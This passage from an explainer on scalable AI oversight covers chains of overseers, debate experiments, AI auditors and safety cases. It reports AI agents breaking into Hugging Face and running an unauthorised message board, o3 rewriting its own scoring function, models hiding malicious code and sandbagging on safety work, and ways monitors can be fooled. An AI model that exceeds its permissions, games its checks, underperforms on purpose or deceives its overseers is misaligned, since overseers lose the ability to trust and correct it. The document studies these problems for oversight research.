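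- Below a threshold *g*₁, the model can't do the task at all, and a little more ability doesn't help.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, the score rises by α points for every point of general ability.
- Above *g*₂, the score stays flat because there is nothing left to gain. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, models' scores roughly followed this pattern, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

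The slope α can differ between the two sides. In debate, the judge's score rose with general ability while the debaters' score stayed flat, probably because the two debaters' improvements largely cancel out. If that continued, better judges would be enough to keep debate working. The result held on three of four question sets, but on the fourth, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, neither side's score changed much.

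When one model hid malicious code in a program and another searched for it, the pattern reversed, and the hiding side gained much more from general ability than the searching side did. The stronger models were no better at hiding the code, only more likely to write malicious code that worked. A steeper slope for the hiding side therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting better at deception.

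### Chains of overseers

An overseer that can't supervise a much stronger system might be able to supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success to get the overall probability.

Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and both slopes are 1. Write *D* for the domain gap, which is how far the final system's score in the contest exceeds the first overseer's. If the chain has *n* equal steps, each overseer faces a system that is ahead of it in the contest by

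d = *D* − 400 + 400 / *n*

points, and a negative *d* means that the overseer is ahead. The whole chain succeeds with probability

(1 / (1 + 10^(d / 400)))^*n*

| Steps | Domain gap 0: each step, whole chain | Domain gap 400: each step, whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0%, 50.0% | 9.1%, 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0%, 57.7% | 24.0%, 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3%, 55.7% | 31.7%, 3.2% |
| 4 | 84.9%, 52.0% | 36.0%, 1.7% |

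With a domain gap of 0, the contest strongly favours overseers. An overseer with the same general ability as the system would lead by 400 points and win 91% of the time. Splitting the jump in ability into two steps helps because each half is much easier than the whole. Adding more steps lowers the overall chance of success, because each step is another chance to lose and even an overseer with a 400-point lead loses 9% of the time.

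With a domain gap of 400, systems of equal ability are evenly matched. Every overseer in the chain then faces a stronger opponent, so a single step works best, and it still fails ten times out of eleven. A longer chain can help only if overseers already have an advantage at equal ability.

The best chain in the table still fails 42% of the time. Engels and colleagues cite the American safety standard for nuclear reactors, which requires that core damage occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For a single step of oversight to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 points. Even a 1% chance of permanently losing control in each round of oversight would reduce the chance of still being in control to one half after 69 rounds.

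### What the estimate for debate assumes

Engels and colleagues then put their measured slopes into the formula. For a general gap of 400 points, the best chains had an estimated success rate of 9.4% to 13.5% in three of their contests and 51.7% in debate. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in debate, so that estimate is less than two percentage points better than no oversight. In the other three contests, an overseer acting at random would almost never win.

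All four estimates also assume that the lines stay straight beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested. An error of 0.1 in a slope shifts the predicted score by 40 points when the general gap is 400, and by 200 points when it is 2,000. A 200-point shift changes a 50% chance to 24% or 76%. Researchers could test this assumption on existing models by fitting the lines to pairs of similar ability and predicting the results for pairs far apart in ability.

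Chatbot Arena scores, the measure of general ability, are also limited because they come from people's votes, and people can't vote for improvements they don't notice. Once models are far enough ahead of the voters, a 400-point gap may no longer represent the same difference in ability as it does today.

The formula also treats a system that loses one contest to its overseer as trustworthy enough to oversee the next system. But when a judge picks the right side of a debate, the result is evidence about one answer, and much weaker evidence about whether the debaters would be reliable overseers.

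Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently. If they tend to fail for the same reason, a chain that survives its first step is more likely to survive the others, so the formula underestimates the chance that the whole chain succeeds. It overestimates that chance if each overseer passes on a slightly more lenient standard than it received, because the errors accumulate. The models in these contests were also only told to deceive, and training them to do it might have produced different slopes.

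### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman systems

A trend line fitted to existing models can't show whether something new happens once systems pass human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superhuman systems is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, according to the *Transcript* that gustaf published (2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

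Yudkowsky has long argued that researchers have to develop their methods on systems too weak to do great harm, then rely on the same methods with systems strong enough to do it, where a failure may leave nobody able to correct it. On this view, a good record with weak systems shows little, because those systems could not have defeated their overseers.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also stress how fast AI can pass the human level. In Go, they write, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If general ability rose that suddenly, there would be little time to test oversight on systems slightly better than people, and methods that rely on a chain of small steps in ability might not work. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction,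 and they want governments to prevent it.

Irving shares more of this worry than his disagreement suggests. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expects a "phase shift" somewhere between human-level and superhuman AI, and that none of today's data comes from beyond it. He said no current method of scalable oversight definitely works at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model. He also wants AI development to slow down now.

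His example from Go supports the same conclusion. If a program trains only against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that beat that opponent but becomes worse at Go, so it loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a good amateur, noticed the same tendency in himself after too many games against weak players. In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, policies similarly learned to fool a frozen judge.

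Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks researchers can learn something about superhuman systems before they exist. He describes three ways to do this. Companies can study the strongest models they have, researchers can design small experiments around an obstacle they expect later, and theorists can analyse a mathematical model of a superhuman system. Exam experiments with a deliberately weak judge are mostly of the second kind.

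The history of obfuscated arguments supports him. Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Her team fixed one weakness after another until debaters began to win with arguments so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. They discovered this problem without a superhuman system. But Irving says there is still no good solution. Experiments of this kind also find only obstacles that people can run into or imagine, and Yudkowsky is largely concerned about the ones they can't.

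Irving also contrasts his view with that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and another co-author of the debate proposal. Irving says Amodei has believed since they worked together at OpenAI that a model trained on good behaviour will generalise to good behaviour as developers scale it up. So Irving is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what research can achieve, but less willing than Amodei to rely on good behaviour generalising.

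This suggests that if oversight fails on an exam when the judge is nearly as capable as the policy, the failure is more likely to carry over to stronger models than a success would be. If training already teaches a policy to fool such a judge, a stronger policy will probably find the same weaknesses and more. A judge that holds up against today's policies may have flaws that those policies are too weak to find.

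Some failures may not carry over to stronger models, though. Irving says today's models lose accuracy after a couple of adversarial turns, whereas people can exchange dozens or even hundreds of points. This may be why further rounds of debate added so little in the experiments of Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues. Better debaters might get more out of a long debate, so a poor result with present models doesn't rule the method out.

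### What an exam question leaves out

Good behaviour on short questions may not carry over to other tasks, even when the model stays the same. Around 2022, Irving's team at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and mostly succeeded. Then they trained it on poetry. Sparrow still answered questions properly, but it would readily write horribly racist poems. Irving says more capable models probably generalise better, but he doesn't think developers should count on it.

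Exam questions differ from open-ended work in at least four ways that matter to an overseer:

| Exam question | Open-ended work | Difficulty for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| She can read the answer in minutes | The work may take days and produce millions of words | She can't read everything |
| Experts agree on the answer | Experts may disagree about what counts as good | No answer key can settle the matter |
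| The model only gives an answer | The model also acts | Her verdict may come after the damage |
| The model usually tries to answer correctly | It may have a reason to do worse | Poor work doesn't prove a lack of ability |

A FAR.AI talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. People who don't understand the science or the implications can't give feedback that improves it. An expert might, but a second expert might want a different report.

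### Agreeing on the task before the work starts

Most methods of oversight check work after the model has done it. In a long task, a misunderstanding at the start can waste all the work that follows. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this in their website experiment by having users make small choices before anyone wrote code. Users could pick or rank options, or say that they didn't care or didn't understand, and the system revised its remaining questions based on their answers.

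They compared this with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that wrote the specification from the user's first request without asking any questions. The table shows the average share of the requirements in a target document that each method's specifications met across 37 test websites.

| Model | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
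| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The study's headline improvement of 54% compares 55.4% with 35.9% for Gemini, but the conversation had made Gemini's specification worse than no conversation. Compared with the better alternative, the improvement is 19%, or nine percentage points. For Claude, it is only about two points, so the large gain with GPT-5 may not be typical.

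The benefits carried over to the finished product. Claude Opus 4.5 built websites from both kinds of specification. An AI judge found that the websites met 65.6% of the requirements when the user had made the small choices, compared with 33.8% when the system had asked her no questions.

These results are encouraging for long tasks, but they are little help in predicting what happens when the criteria are disputed. Zhou and colleagues had a language model write each target document from a real website, then divided the document into separate requirements that a judge could check. This gave the experiment an answer key much like an exam's. A real client might change her mind halfway through, or ask for something that a professional would advise against, and then nobody could say which document was the right target.

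### Reading what a thousand agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its report in August. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR's small team had to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up without permission. METR had AI agents do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

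METR said that its analysis agents were often unreliable and may have made mistakes that nobody caught. One of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also said that its method would not have protected it against analysis agents that tried to deceive it.

No exam experiment in this field has tested oversight under these conditions. The overseers had no answer key for what the agents had done or why, and nobody read the transcripts until after the break-in. The overseers could read only a small part of the evidence themselves, so they had to trust one set of AI systems to report on another.

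Hall and Thompson measured how far such trust is justified, using an earlier METR collection of transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without misbehaviour, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

Some of the cases were easier to catch than real ones would be. In one, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that every submission would now count as correct. All the auditors caught it. Most of the sandbagging came from models that METR had told to do badly, and METR then edited the instruction out of the transcripts. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave fewer signs.

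Even an auditor that detects 80% of misbehaviour raises mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of them and misses 20, but it also flags 495 transcripts without any, so only about one flag in seven is correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't suitable where people must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

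That estimate has to correct for the auditor's mistakes:

share misbehaving = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and the formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. If the false alarm rate were 5.5%, the same flag rate would give only about 0.3%. So the estimate is good when misbehaviour is common, but when it is rare, the investigators need to know the false alarm rate very precisely, and a rate measured on old transcripts may not hold for new ones.

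### When a model does worse on purpose

An answer key shows that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model could have given the right one. Researchers running oversight experiments usually assume that a model will give the right answer if it can, unless someone tells it to argue for another. That assumption could be wrong if a model had its own objections to the work.

A model with ethical doubts about a piece of safety research could do worse work without telling anyone, and its low score would then look just like a lack of ability. If it openly refused, people would know it was unwilling.

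Researchers could test for this by giving the model matched tasks and changing only the stated purpose. If it solved 50% of them when the instructions called the work capabilities research and 40% when they called it safety research, it would probably be holding back on the safety research, which researchers couldn't tell from either score alone.

Experimenters could run the same comparison on an exam by presenting each question under several purposes. They would need about 390 independent questions under each purpose to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%. GPQA Diamond is too small, but HLE-Gold's 668 verified questions would be enough.

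*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan to automate such checks at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. People would ask whether a model sandbags, and an assistant would turn the question into a program. In Steinhardt's example, the program has one model write a batch of tasks and gives each task to the model under test twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports sandbagging. A person can rerun the code and read the replies.

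This needs no answer key, but it needs a grader that can tell skilled work from unskilled. It also finds only the differences that somebody thought to test. If a model did worse only when the purpose was safety research, a program that just added or removed an evaluation label might miss this. Steinhardt plans to train the assistant on many such programs so that it learns where a model's behaviour changes, but Transluce has not yet shown that this works.

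### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics seems to avoid this problem, because a computer can check a formal proof of any length. In a formal proof, the writer states every definition, assumption and step in a language that a program such as Lean can read. The program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it has no bugs, it will reject any false step, no matter who wrote the proof, how persuasive they are or whether any person could follow it.

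Irving wants to use this at Resolution. A checker gives a reliable reward, so AI systems can train on proofs without a human judge. He expects this to speed up theoretical work on alignment.

People have to judge whether the theorem means what they intended, because the checker only checks the proof. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list and writes the requirement as "each item in the output is at least as large as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The person who wrote the requirement forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

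The first theorem for prover-estimator debate had this kind of problem because its definition of stability was incorrect. A proof checker can check that a theorem follows from its definition of stability, but not whether the definition captures what the designers meant or whether real arguments are stable in that sense.

Still, checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. The overseer may have to read one page of definitions instead of 300 pages of argument. She should write that page herself or check it very carefully, because a policy rewarded for accepted proofs benefits if the statement is easier to prove than the one she wanted.

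Much open-ended work can't be put into formal statements. A proof that a bridge will stand depends on assumptions about the steel and the soil, which someone has to check by measurement. There is no formal definition of a fair policy report, and people would disagree about any that was proposed.

### Which parts of a safety case exams could support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows what such an argument might look like for an AI agent that could sabotage the research it does inside an AI company. According to its summary, debate would solve outer alignment (making the training reward favour what the developers want) if they also had exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

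Exams could provide evidence about each part, though not equally good evidence:

| Part of the argument | What an exam could show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Training through debate favours honest answers | Whether the policy's answers become more accurate and the judge stays reliable | Whether this lasts with policies far beyond the judge |
| Exploration guarantees | Whether training brings out an ability that researchers taught a model to withhold | Whether a model withholds abilities that nobody knows it has |
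| A solution to obfuscated arguments | Whether debaters can defeat long, flawed solutions when the key locates the flaw | Whether they can when no expert knows where it is |
| Good human input | How often people make the same mistake as one another | How they judge questions on which people disagree |

The evidence is best for the first row, where Kenton and colleagues' training experiment is a start. To test exploration, researchers would train a model to do badly on questions it can answer, use the answer key to measure how much ability it is hiding, and then measure how much of that ability debate training recovers. But underperformance that researchers trained into a model deliberately may be easier to remove than underperformance that developed without anyone intending it.

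The safety case also needs more than a reward that favours honesty. The agent has to stay honest during deployment, and the work must be able to tolerate some errors. The sketch relies on continued training to keep the agent honest. An exam with a fixed set of questions can't show how an agent's behaviour changes over months of use.

An exam result can't rule out rare failures either. If an overseer made no mistakes on all 668 questions of HLE-Gold, the 95% upper limit on her error rate for similar questions would still be about 0.45%. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, she would have to make no mistakes on about 30,000 questions, and the answer key would have to be free of errors too. Such a limit might be acceptable for an agent whose individual mistakes do little harm, because people can find and correct some of them later. For an irreversible action, a safety case needs something stronger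 than a perfect exam score, such as a barrier that prevents the agent from taking the action.
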